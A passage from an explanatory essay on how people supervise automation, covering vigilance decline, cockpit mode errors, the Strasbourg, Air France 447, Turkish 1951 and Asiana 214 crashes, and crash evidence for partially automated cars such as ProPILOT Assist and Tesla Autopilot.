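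Some evidence from real work supports him. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity to signs of cancer did not fall over time, and suggest the stakes may explain it. Even in laboratories, the decrement sometimes disappears when tasks are more complicated. In experiments from the 1960s, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. The smooth curve in textbooks is an average, and few individuals follow it.

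But radar crews failed on patrol despite the high stakes, and their failures were the reason for Mackworth's experiments. Hemmerich and colleagues reply to Hancock that studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring have found similar declines in realistic settings. The mammogram result is also compatible with the prevalence effect, since radiologists can be as good at the end of a session as at the beginning and still miss too many cancers because cancers are rare.

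Even if Hancock's account were entirely right, it would not make partial automation safe. The manual of a Level 2 car tells the owner to monitor the car constantly, which is the kind of enforced monitoring he describes. If people resist monitoring because someone has imposed it on them, owners will resist it too, and they may be alone in the car when they do.

Laboratory tasks could also understate the problem. Mackworth's participants saw a signal every two minutes or so, while the driver in the example above would wait 1,670 hours. Nearly all experimenters have raised the signal rate to collect enough data, but frequent signals give participants a reason to keep watching that the owner of a good car lacks.

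## Why do operators misread what the automation is doing?

A person can watch a machine closely and still be wrong about what it is doing. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) describe a simulator test in which they cut the radio signal that an airliner's autopilot was following down to the runway. The signal's indicator disappeared from the main flight display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice anything was wrong, although they were looking straight at that display. They weren't bored or distracted, so rest breaks and rewards would probably have helped little.

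### Modes and how they change

A mode is a setting that determines what a machine does with a given instruction. In a mode error, someone does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Donald Norman, whom Sarter and Woods quote, says people make more errors when they have to do the same thing differently in different modes. Drivers make mode errors even with ordinary cruise control, which they can learn to use in a minute.

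Sarter and Woods studied the Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude. Pilots could type a whole route into a keyboard unit, or dial a single target into a panel and press a button for the mode that would fly to it. Short abbreviations on the main flight display showed which modes were active, meaning they were controlling the aircraft, and which were armed, meaning they would take over once some condition was met. For instance, when a pilot arms the approach mode, the aircraft stays on its old heading until it picks up the runway's radio beam, and the approach mode then becomes active without another button press.

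The automation can change modes without the pilot asking, such as when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or a built-in protection activates. If a 737 pilot orders a climb or descent so steep that the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the system drops the ordered vertical speed and switches to another mode, which can change the rate of climb or descent dramatically.

The same input can also have different effects at different moments. Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. If the pilot chose a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target, it entered a mode called "open descent". In this mode, the engines went to idle and the autopilot held speed by pointing the nose down. They say the pilot probably did not know he was that close to the old target, so he had no reason to expect a mode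 change. The crew discovered it ten seconds before impact. The crews of Turkish Airlines 1951 and Asiana 214 also wrongly assumed that the automation was maintaining their speed.

A normal 737-300 take-off shows the steps from input to display. The autothrottle is the part of the system that moves the thrust levers.

| Stage | What happens | Display | If the pilot pulls the levers back |
|---|---|---|---|
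| Start of the roll | The pilot pushes the levers forward and presses the take-off buttons | ARM | They stay back |
| Up to 64 knots | The autothrottle drives the levers to take-off thrust | N1 | They move forward again |
| From 64 knots | The autothrottle leaves the levers where they are | THR HOLD | They stay back |

A pilot who abandons the take-off at 40 knots must disconnect the autothrottle as well as pull the thrust levers back. Otherwise the autothrottle, working as designed, will return the engines to take-off thrust while the pilot is trying to stop.

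### What airline pilots did not know

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 45% agreed that there were still modes and features they did not understand. The pilots also described incidents, including 28 in which the system had changed mode without a command. Only 15% of those asked had replied, and pilots with incidents to report were presumably more likely to reply.

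Researchers call it an automation surprise when a machine behaves in a way its supervisor did not expect, often while working as designed. In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, but the crew did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. The autopilot was engaged and a descent was programmed, yet the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down. While the crew worked out why, the speed fell from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent, the aircraft dived at 6,000 feet per minute to regain its planned path. Earl Wiener, who had surveyed Boeing 757 pilots a few years earlier, said the most common questions in automated cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

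Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews in training and used what they learned to design an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty pilots flew it one at a time, while an instructor acted as both co-pilot and air traffic controller. Fourteen had airline experience on the aircraft, averaging about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. At quiet moments, the experimenters asked what the automation would do next, or how the pilot would handle an event they could not simulate.

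Most of the pilots managed the routine work, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. Unusual situations exposed the gaps:

- Asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and did not know the reason.
- Only five expected both the "N1" and "THR HOLD" indications during the take-off.
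- Only five knew the altitude at which the mode for breaking off a landing would become available.
- Seven knew no way to get out of the approach mode once the aircraft was following the beam. Another seven suggested at least one method that would not have worked, which could cost vital seconds if a controller ordered a turn to avoid another aircraft.

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, traces mode problems to difficulty in identifying the current mode and in understanding and predicting its behaviour. The simulator pilots had most trouble with understanding and prediction. Some could explain the take-off sequence afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. Others had been unaware of gaps in their knowledge, and one said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

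The study shows that trained pilots with substantial experience can operate a system every day while misunderstanding parts of it, but it does not show how often airline crews get into trouble. Sarter and Woods chose situations they already suspected were difficult, and the pilots gave their take-off answers verbally, so some might have held the levers back by force in a real emergency. On the other hand, the experimenters told the pilots not to hurry, and on a busy approach they would have to. The study also had no comparison group in an older cockpit.

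### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 flying from Lyon hit a wooded mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. It had started its final descent in the right place, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). But it descended at about 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800.

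The crew had planned a descent angle of 3.3°. On the A320's autopilot panel, pilots used the same knob and window to set either an angle or a vertical speed, depending on the mode. An entry of "33" meant 3.3° in flight path angle mode but 3,300 feet per minute in vertical speed mode.

The two are related by

descent rate = ground speed × tan(descent angle)

At a ground speed of 137 knots, a descent angle of 3.3° produces a descent rate of 800 feet per minute, while a rate of 3,300 feet per minute requires an angle of more than 13°. The controller had cleared the aircraft down to 5,000 feet, and the aircraft hit the mountain at about 2,620 feet. Descending between those heights takes three minutes at the planned 800 feet per minute and about 43 seconds at the actual 3,300.

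The recorded data showed that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode. They could not show why the pilot had selected that rate, and the Commission wrote that it could not establish the reason with any certainty. It was left with these explanations:

| Explanation | The Commission's view |
|---|---|
| The crew believed the autopilot was in angle mode, because they forgot to change it or pressed the wrong button | "Quite probable" |
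| The captain knew it was in vertical speed mode but dialled in the "33" he remembered from the briefing | "Quite probable" |
| The mode button failed, or the panel passed a wrong value to the autopilot | "Not very probable" |

Only the first explanation of the Strasbourg crash involves mode confusion, although people often cite the crash as a proven case of it. In the second, the captain had the mode right but entered what the Commission calls a "dimensionless number". The ambiguous window could have contributed to either error.

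For the accident to happen, the crew also had to miss the unusually low nose, the rising speed and a vertical speed four times what it should have been. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) lists several reasons why they did not react. A late change of plan had left both pilots absorbed in lining up with the runway, they barely spoke, and they skipped the height checks the procedure required. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. So inattention played a part, but the pilots were concentrating on the horizontal path and had left the vertical one entirely to the autopilot. The captain had noticed an excessive descent on another A320 the previous month, and had overridden the autopilot to stop it.

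The Commission estimated from reported incidents that about once in every 100,000 flying hours, a crew failed for some time to notice an error of this sort. It warned that such figures tend to be too low. A320s had flown 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, so at that rate there would have been about 14 such errors. Crews evidently corrected nearly all of them in time.

### An error that the automation makes possible

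If either of the likelier explanations is right, the autopilot did not fail, because it held the descent rate the crew had set. The accident therefore belongs in the added-harm term *a*, not in f × m. A pilot flying by hand can descend too steeply, but not by entering an angle in a window set to vertical speed. Sarter and Woods argue more generally in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that designers who add modes without helping people keep track of them create new kinds of error.

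### The same confusion in a car

A car has far fewer modes than an airliner, but its driver usually has no training in them. Many Level 2 cars let drivers use speed control with or without lane centring, which steers to keep the car in its lane. Lane centring can also switch off by itself when the camera loses the lane markings, while speed control stays on. The car then drops from Level 2 to Level 1 and the driver has to steer, but the only sign of this may be a small change of symbol on the dashboard.

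On a straight road, the car may feel much the same for a moment whether lane centring is on or off. At 60 mph, a six-foot-wide car that starts in the middle of a twelve-foot lane and points one degree off course drifts sideways by about a foot and a half each second and reaches the line in two seconds. A driver who believes that lane centring is on may see the drift and wait for the car to correct it. Watching the road is not enough, because the driver can't tell from it whether the system is steering.

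Drivers can also be wrong about which level of automation is active. A car might offer Level 3 on some motorways and hands-free Level 2 on others. Both feel like being driven, but only Level 3 allows the driver to stop watching the road. A driver who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 will stop watching and believe this is allowed. The opposite mistake is merely inconvenient. What looks like complacency may therefore be a misunderstanding, which telling drivers to pay attention would not correct.

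Sarter and Woods's percentages can't be applied to drivers, who have simpler controls and less training. Researchers can measure drivers' misunderstanding directly by asking them at random moments whether the car is steering and who must watch the road, then comparing their answers with the car's log. Asking drivers afterwards whether they understood the system would give much weaker evidence, since several of the pilots did not know what they had misunderstood.

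### Fewer modes, clearer displays or more training

Sarter and Woods's simplest advice is to reduce the number and complexity of modes. Pilots were already doing this themselves by sticking to a few they knew well. But different modes suit different situations, and manufacturers have to satisfy many customers. Near the ground, experienced pilots in the simulator mostly used simple modes that needed little typing, and they programmed the computer at high altitude, when they had time. Removing a mode may therefore remove something useful.

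Clearer displays are the obvious remedy for the kind of misreading that occurred at Strasbourg. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) called for the panel to show descent values unambiguously, in their proper units, and for the main flight display to show the target too. A window reading "3300 ft/min" is hard to mistake for 3.3°. The Commission also criticised the small text labels that showed modes in new airliners, because a pilot who only glances at them can get "a wrong mental picture".

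However, a display can show the right information in a way that operators miss. The pilots who lost the runway beam were looking at the correct instrument, but the only sign of trouble was that something had disappeared. Sarter and Woods suggested announcing mode changes through sound or touch, because pilots often have a lot to look at. They did not test this, and wrote that researchers had barely begun the work needed to give designers firm advice.

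Training helps with some errors. Five of the six trainees in the simulator forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But five of the experienced pilots tried to start an approach without first lowering the selected altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. French regulators warned A320 operators about confusing vertical speed with flight path angle within a month of the Strasbourg crash, as the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993) records. The Commission still thought that lapses in cross-checking could recur whatever the level of training, so it also wanted the controls changed.

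The machine could also block commands that look like mistakes. Sarter and Woods object that it would keep interrupting at the wrong times unless it knew what the user intended. A ground proximity warning avoids this problem because it responds to the terrain, regardless of what the crew intended.

Mode problems persisted in cockpits after the early 1990s. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) was still discussing how to keep the industry's attention on them, partly because airlines were replacing older approach procedures with ones that use more automatic guidance.

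A designer can remove a particular ambiguity without removing the pilot or building a better autopilot. Relabelling the A320's window would make one deadly error less likely without changing anything else about the crew's job. Similarly, if a car's lane centring drops out, the car could sound a distinct alarm and start phasing out speed control too, so that the driver doesn't think the whole system is still working. It would have to do this gradually, because a car that slows suddenly on a motorway endangers the traffic behind.

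## What do airline accidents show about sudden takeovers?

An autopilot can also stop flying altogether, and the crew must then take over at once. Investigators have reconstructed in detail three crashes in which the crew took over from the automation wrongly or too late: Air France 447 and Turkish Airlines 1951 in 2009, and Asiana 214 in 2013. All three aircraft ended up too slow, with the nose too high. A wing that meets the air at too steep an angle stalls, meaning it no longer produces enough lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose and let the aircraft regain speed, and the aircraft loses height as it does so.

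### Air France 447

Early on 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. The autopilot disconnected after the computers received conflicting readings from the airspeed probes, which ice crystals had probably blocked. All 228 people on board died. The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, worked out the sequence from the flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the seabed 23 months later.

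| Time since disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | An alarm sounds. The co-pilot in the right seat says he has the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left speed display is correct again. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and still climbing |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning starts. The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
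| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends |

The co-pilots had been paying attention. A few minutes earlier they had turned 12 degrees to avoid bad weather and warned the cabin crew about turbulence. But the aircraft rolled by 8 degrees in the first two seconds, and the pilot flying became absorbed in levelling the wings. He also pulled the nose up far too hard for that altitude, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. The BEA attributed his first reaction to startle but could not establish why he kept pulling.

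Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning. The BEA thought the pilot flying may have believed they were going too fast, since he reduced thrust and later said, "I have the impression we have speed". He also had reasons to doubt the warning. It had sounded briefly at the start, then stopped. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows a pilot where to point the nose, was indicating nose up. Many pilots believed this type of aircraft could not stall, because its computers normally prevent it, but the loss of airspeed data had removed that protection too.

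Later, the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings they used to detect a stall, and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he seems to have responded by pulling up.

Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft left the conditions in which it could keep flying. The BEA judged that two minutes after the disconnection, only an exceptionally purposeful crew could perhaps have recovered. It attributed the accident to the crew's control inputs, their failure to connect the loss of speed readings with the right procedure, and their failure to recognise the stall. It also blamed the lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude and the lack of a clear display showing that the measured speeds disagreed.

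Both co-pilots had practised an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator in the previous six months. The exercise did not include the stream of fault messages that the real failure produced, and crews trained for the emergency at low altitude.

### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam when one of its two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, read −8 feet. The autothrottle relied on that altimeter, while the autopilot in use relied on the other one, which was working. As the aircraft started down the glide path to the runway, the autothrottle cut the engines to idle, as it normally does below 27 feet, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). The aircraft was then at 1,950 feet, according to AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed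 Boeing 737, Investigators Say*. The autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the glide path, so the aircraft slowed.

No alarm sounded when the failure occurred. The first sign was the word "RETARD" on the main displays. At 750 feet the speed dropped below the 144 knots the crew had selected, and at 126 knots the frame of the speed indicator started to flash. The crew reacted only when the stall warning came at 460 feet. At a normal descent rate of about 700 feet per minute, the speed had by then been too low for roughly 25 seconds.

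The first officer immediately pushed the control column and thrust levers forward. The captain then took control, which probably interrupted him, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle because nobody had yet switched it off. Nine seconds after the warning began, one of them pushed the levers fully forward, but the aircraft had already stalled 350 feet above the ground. Nine people died, including all three pilots in the cockpit. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the aircraft would have kept flying if the crew had carried out the recovery procedure correctly as soon as the warning started.

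The crew presumably believed the autothrottle was holding their selected speed. The Board found that they could not have known the autothrottle was using the faulty altimeter, because neither their manuals nor their training covered this. But they could have seen the speed falling. They were still working through the landing checklist, although the airline required them to abandon the landing if they had not finished it by 1,000 feet. The Board named the faulty altimeter, the failure to monitor speed and nose attitude, and the botched recovery as causes.

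### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul was too high on a visual approach to San Francisco. At 11:26:26 the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode, expecting it to steepen the descent. He had already set the target altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. At 11:26:33 this put the autothrottle into "HOLD", a mode in which it does not control speed. Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reproduces these timings from the US investigation.

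None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. At 11:27:15 the aircraft passed through 500 feet at its target speed of 137 knots, but the engines were idling and it was still slowing. Sixteen seconds later it was at 219 feet and 122 knots. The instructor in the right-hand seat said "speed" at 11:27:43 and pushed the thrust levers forward. The stall warning came three seconds later. The aircraft then hit a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

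The crew thus had about 70 seconds to notice that the autothrottle had stopped controlling speed, and 28 seconds to notice that they were below their target. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that the pilot flying believed the autothrottle was "always working". According to FlightGlobal, a test pilot from the US aviation regulator who was flying a 787, which has a similar system, told investigators that he did not understand this feature either.

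The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) attributed the crash to the mismanaged descent, the accidental switching off of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of speed, and the late decision to abandon the landing. It listed complex automation, poor documentation and training, and fatigue among the contributing factors.

NTSB investigator William Bramble said that an active autothrottle would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the crash, according to ABC7 News' *NTSB releases final report on Asiana Airlines crash*.

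### Monitoring, understanding and skill

The crews in these crashes failed in different ways, and only the Air France crew had to deal with an automatic handover. Writers on automation nevertheless often group the crashes as examples of pilots who relied too much on the machine.

| Flight | Monitoring | Understanding | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | The second pilot noticed the climb late | The crew never recognised the stall | Abrupt inputs at an altitude where the pilots had not trained to fly by hand |
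| Turkish Airlines 1951 | The crew missed about 25 seconds of low speed | The crew did not know which altimeter the autothrottle was using | Nine seconds passed before full thrust |
| Asiana 214 | The crew missed most of 28 seconds of low speed | The pilot flying thought the autothrottle was holding the speed | The pilot flying had little practice at this kind of approach |

Better vigilance would probably have saved the Turkish crew, even though they knew nothing about the altimeter fault. It would have helped the Air France crew much less, because they noticed the disconnection immediately but misread what followed. In the Asiana accident, the misunderstanding came before the lapse in vigilance. The pilot flying thought the autothrottle was holding the speed, so he had little reason to check it. His confusion resembles the mode errors that Sarter and Woods found in their simulator.

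In two of the three cases, manufacturers also relied on the crew to make up for a known weakness. According to Albright's *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951*, Boeing knew that a faulty altimeter could make the autothrottle cut thrust in flight, but reasoned that the cockpit had enough warnings to alert the crew. Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that ice could block the airspeed probes. According to the BEA, they considered the risk under control because there was a procedure for lost airspeed, although crews repeatedly failed to apply it. They assumed, without measuring it, that the miss rate *m* in the earlier formula was low.

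### Which skills fade

Bainbridge predicted that operators who only monitored an automated system would lose their manual skills. Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler (2014) tested something close to this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

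Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. This suggests that staying involved protects the skill, but less capable pilots may simply find it harder to stay involved. The study did not follow the same pilots over years of automated flying, so it shows which skills were weak but not how far they had declined.

The result fits part of what happened on Air France 447, where the crew could not work out which instruments to believe. But the pilot flying also handled the aircraft badly, and calling this skill "decay" may be misleading, because neither co-pilot had ever trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

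Ordinary flying would not have filled that gap. The pilot flying had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew each of these by hand for five minutes, his manual flying would have totalled less than three hours, under 1% of his flying time, all of it near the ground. The other co-pilot had not landed an A330 for nearly three months before this trip. He flew the outward leg to Rio himself to keep his qualification valid.

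The Asiana pilot had 9,684 flight hours, but only about 33 were on real flights in the 777. He had never before flown a visual approach in a real 777 without a glideslope, the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* slides describe him as "experienced but lacked critical flying skills". The airline's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The NTSB thought that with more manual flying in training, he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. That is a judgement about one pilot, and either fatigue or his misunderstanding of the autothrottle could have led to the same result.

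### The flights that did not crash

Investigators write long reports on flights that crash and seldom on flights where the crew dealt with the same problem. Before Air France 447 crashed, other crews had also lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude. The BEA found that the crews in these incidents never applied the emergency manoeuvre, and nearly all who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. Yet in the incidents that Airbus and the airline knew about, no aircraft had strayed far from its flight path. Crews could therefore misunderstand this failure and still survive it, presumably because they made gentler control inputs than the crew of Air France 447.

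Albright notes that the Turkish Airlines 737 had also gone into "retard" mode in the air on two earlier flights. Those flights evidently landed safely, since the aircraft was still in service.

The Turkish and Asiana crews both continued an approach that their own rules required them to abandon. But crews continue about 97% of such unstable approaches to landing, according to industry statistics that Lacagnina cites from the US investigation. Almost any crew would have done the same, so the decision to continue does little to explain why these two aircraft crashed and others did not.

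This evidence doesn't give a rate of successful interventions. To calculate one, researchers would need every case in which automation failed or misled a crew, including those the crew corrected in a second and never reported. The BEA notes that crews often describe incidents imprecisely, so investigators can lose the cockpit recordings that would show what happened.

The long-run safety record is the best-known argument against the idea that cockpit automation is dangerous. Airline accident rates have fallen greatly since the first jets, and in Airbus's statistics each of four successive generations of jet airliner has had a lower fatal accident rate than the one before, from early jets with dials to aircraft whose computers limit what a pilot can command. Christopher Hart, then acting chairman of the NTSB, said at the Asiana hearing that "Automation has made aviation safer", as AOPA reported.

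As automation spread, though, engines became more reliable, forecasting and air traffic control improved, and airlines taught crews to work together and question one another. Newer aircraft may also be more common at airlines with better maintenance and training. "Automation" includes systems that monitor the pilot, such as ground proximity warnings, and their benefits do not show that people supervise autopilots well.

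The accident record still makes it unlikely that autopilots and autothrottles made flying much more dangerous overall. If they had, other improvements would have had to cancel that harm and also produce the whole fall in accidents. A small increase in risk could remain hidden in the trend.

### What pilots have that drivers lack

Airlines select their pilots, train them for each type of aircraft and test them regularly in simulators. Each of the two Air France co-pilots had completed several training sessions or checks in the previous year. Car owners, by contrast, can start using partial automation the day they buy the car, without any training.

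Airliners also carry at least two pilots, and at least three were on board in each of these crashes. The extra people helped only partly. On Air France 447, the second co-pilot told his colleague several times to descend, and the nose came down for a while. The observer on the Asiana flight called out "sink rate" three times, and the other two slowed the descent, but no one was checking the thrust. A second person can also cause harm, as the Turkish captain probably did when he took over from a first officer who had already begun the right recovery.

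Norman credited pilots with extra time, but they have it mainly at cruising height. The Turkish and Asiana crews had well under a minute after their speed fell below its target. Even the Air France crew, who were cruising, had less than a minute before the aircraft left the conditions in which it could fly. Drivers often have only seconds. The autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected without advance notice, whereas Level 3 cars are designed to request a takeover while the system is still driving.

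Trained crews have failed at sudden takeovers, and ordinary drivers would probably do much worse if they had to understand a complicated system quickly. But a driver's task is often simpler. If a car has stopped ahead, the driver needs to brake, and can usually see this through the windscreen without comparing instruments or remembering a procedure. Aviation accidents are therefore better evidence about how people misread automation than about how quickly a driver can brake.

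### Worse than none, or worse than full?

Aviation does not support the claim that intermediate autonomy is worse than no automation. The autothrottle on the Turkish Airlines flight caused a loss of thrust that would not have happened if the crew had been setting power by hand, but three accidents cannot show how many other crashes automation prevented. The long-run record offers modest evidence that intermediate autonomy is safer than no automation.

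Airline accidents also don't show that intermediate autonomy is worse than full autonomy, because no airline flies passengers without pilots to provide a comparison. In the Turkish crash, the second altimeter had the correct height, so a more capable system that compared the two readings could have avoided cutting the engines to idle. Boeing could have made that change without removing either pilot.

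Airline incidents count against the strongest claim, that removing the person from the same machine would make it safer. When the airspeed readings failed on earlier flights, the autopilot could not be relied on to keep flying, and the crews landed safely. Without pilots, those flights would probably have crashed too.

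## Do cars with partial automation crash more?

One of the best attempts to compare similar cars with and without partial automation comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) used police crash reports from 17 US states between 2013 and 2022. She studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, some with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, some with BMW's Driving Assistant Plus. Both are Level 2 systems that require the driver's hands on the wheel.

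The manufacturers told her which features each car had, and odometer readings gave an estimate of the miles driven. She counted only crashes that the systems might plausibly prevent, those in which the car hit the one ahead or drifted out of its lane. She also adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex.

Every car with partial automation also had crash avoidance features, which step in only when danger arises. One such feature is automatic emergency braking. On motorways, Rogues that had it but no partial automation hit the car ahead 49% less often than Rogues without it. The table therefore compares cars that had both partial automation and crash avoidance features with cars that had only the crash avoidance features. A ratio below 1 means fewer crashes per mile with partial automation, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

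| Crash type | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue, hitting the car ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Rogue, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Rogues with ProPILOT Assist crashed about a quarter less on motorways. But the gap was at least as large on slow local roads, where drivers seldom use the system, so something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible. Better headlights may be one reason. IIHS (2024) reports that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, and Cicchino found the largest motorway gap in lane departures, 43%, in the dark. In other IIHS research, headlights of that quality cut single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, so they may explain only part of the gap. Buyers who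 paid extra for the system may also drive differently.

A crude correction is to treat the gap on slow roads as a measure of these other differences and divide by it. For rear-end crashes, 0.74 / 0.57 is 1.30, or 30% more motorway crashes than expected. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.0, anything from a modest benefit to a doubling of crashes. The correction is also biased towards showing harm if owners of automated cars do more of their driving on motorways, because Cicchino could not split the mileage by road type.

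Insurance claims show no clear effect either. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister body of IIHS, studied the same models in 2021. Claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for Rogues with emergency braking and a collision warning, and ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. For the BMWs, claims were 13% lower with those features and 25% lower when the cars also had adaptive cruise control, but adding lane centring did not reduce them further. The claims come from all types of road and include minor bumps in slow traffic, so they would hide most of any effect on motorways.

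### No added benefit is not added harm

The main weakness of both studies is that nobody knew whether the system was on when a car crashed, or how often its owner used it. Cicchino cites a trial in which drivers used Volvo's system for 8% to 20% of their motorway miles on average, though individual drivers ranged from 0.2% to 65%. In another study, over a quarter of the General Motors cars had Super Cruise, a hands-free system, but their drivers never used it.

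Low use dilutes any effect. Let u be the share of miles with the system on, and r the crash rate with it on divided by the rate with it off. Comparing cars that have the system with cars that don't then gives a ratio of

R = 1 − u + u × r

Suppose BMW drivers used the system for 20% of their motorway miles. R would be 0.8 if the system prevented every lane departure while it was on, and 1.17 if it increased them by 85%. Both values lie within Cicchino's interval for the BMWs, so her result is consistent with either an excellent system or a dangerous one.

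Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and she recommended safeguards in case it causes some. IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats", which is a fair summary of the evidence for a benefit. But the comparison also implies that partial automation doesn't cause crashes, and these studies can't show that.

She also reviews studies of Super Cruise. One found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between General Motors cars with and without it. In another, Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving by hand in similar conditions. That is some evidence in its favour, although hard braking is only a rough guide to crashes.

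Any national benefit would be small. In 2021, the crashes these systems might prevent on interstate highways made up only 6% of all police-reported crashes in the United States. If drivers used partial automation for half their interstate miles, it could prevent at most about 3% of police-reported crashes. The potential harm is not limited in the same way, because a system can also cause crashes that would not otherwise have happened.

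### A failure the driver had caught before

On 23 March 2018, an Apple engineer crashed in Mountain View, California, while driving to work in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash from the car's data.

About six seconds before impact, Autopilot steered the car left out of its lane and into the paved triangle between the motorway and an exit ramp. Two seconds later, Autopilot no longer detected a car in front, so it began accelerating from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75. The car hit the crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph. The collision warning and emergency braking did not activate, because Tesla had not designed them to detect such an object. The driver neither braked nor steered, and he died in hospital.

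The driver had a strategy game open on his phone. In the 19 minutes before the crash, the car twice displayed a warning to put his hands on the wheel and once sounded an alarm. But in those conditions Autopilot gave its first warning only after three minutes without hands on the wheel, so his hands could be off the wheel for the final six seconds without triggering one.

The driver knew about this fault. He had told his family and a friend that Autopilot steered towards that barrier, and the car's logs show two similar swerves, on 27 February and 19 March, which he corrected within two seconds. After the second, he texted his friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". Yet his phone's logs show that he played during his commute every day that week, including the day of the second swerve. Just telling drivers about a system's weaknesses may therefore not do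 much to keep them watching.

The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's steering and to the driver's distraction and overreliance, and said that the car's poor monitoring of its driver contributed. In the earlier formula, this is a failure (f) that the supervisor missed (m). A driver steering by hand might also have been looking at a phone, but the car would not have steered itself out of its lane. An unrepaired crash cushion, which had nothing to do with automation, also contributed to the death. Another car, presumably under manual control, had crushed the cushion 11 days before, and its driver survived. The NTSB thought the Tesla driver would most likely have survived too if someone had repaired it.

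### The federal investigations

In April 2024 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed a nearly three-year investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that covered 956 crashes, as Quartz reported. Its analysts set aside about half of them, including 165 in which another vehicle was at fault and 131 that were indeterminate, according to NHTSA. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path. An attentive driver would have had time to respond in crashes of this type, according to the findings that InsideEVs quotes. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports that in 78 crashes drivers had at least five seconds to respond but did not brake or steer to avoid the hazard.

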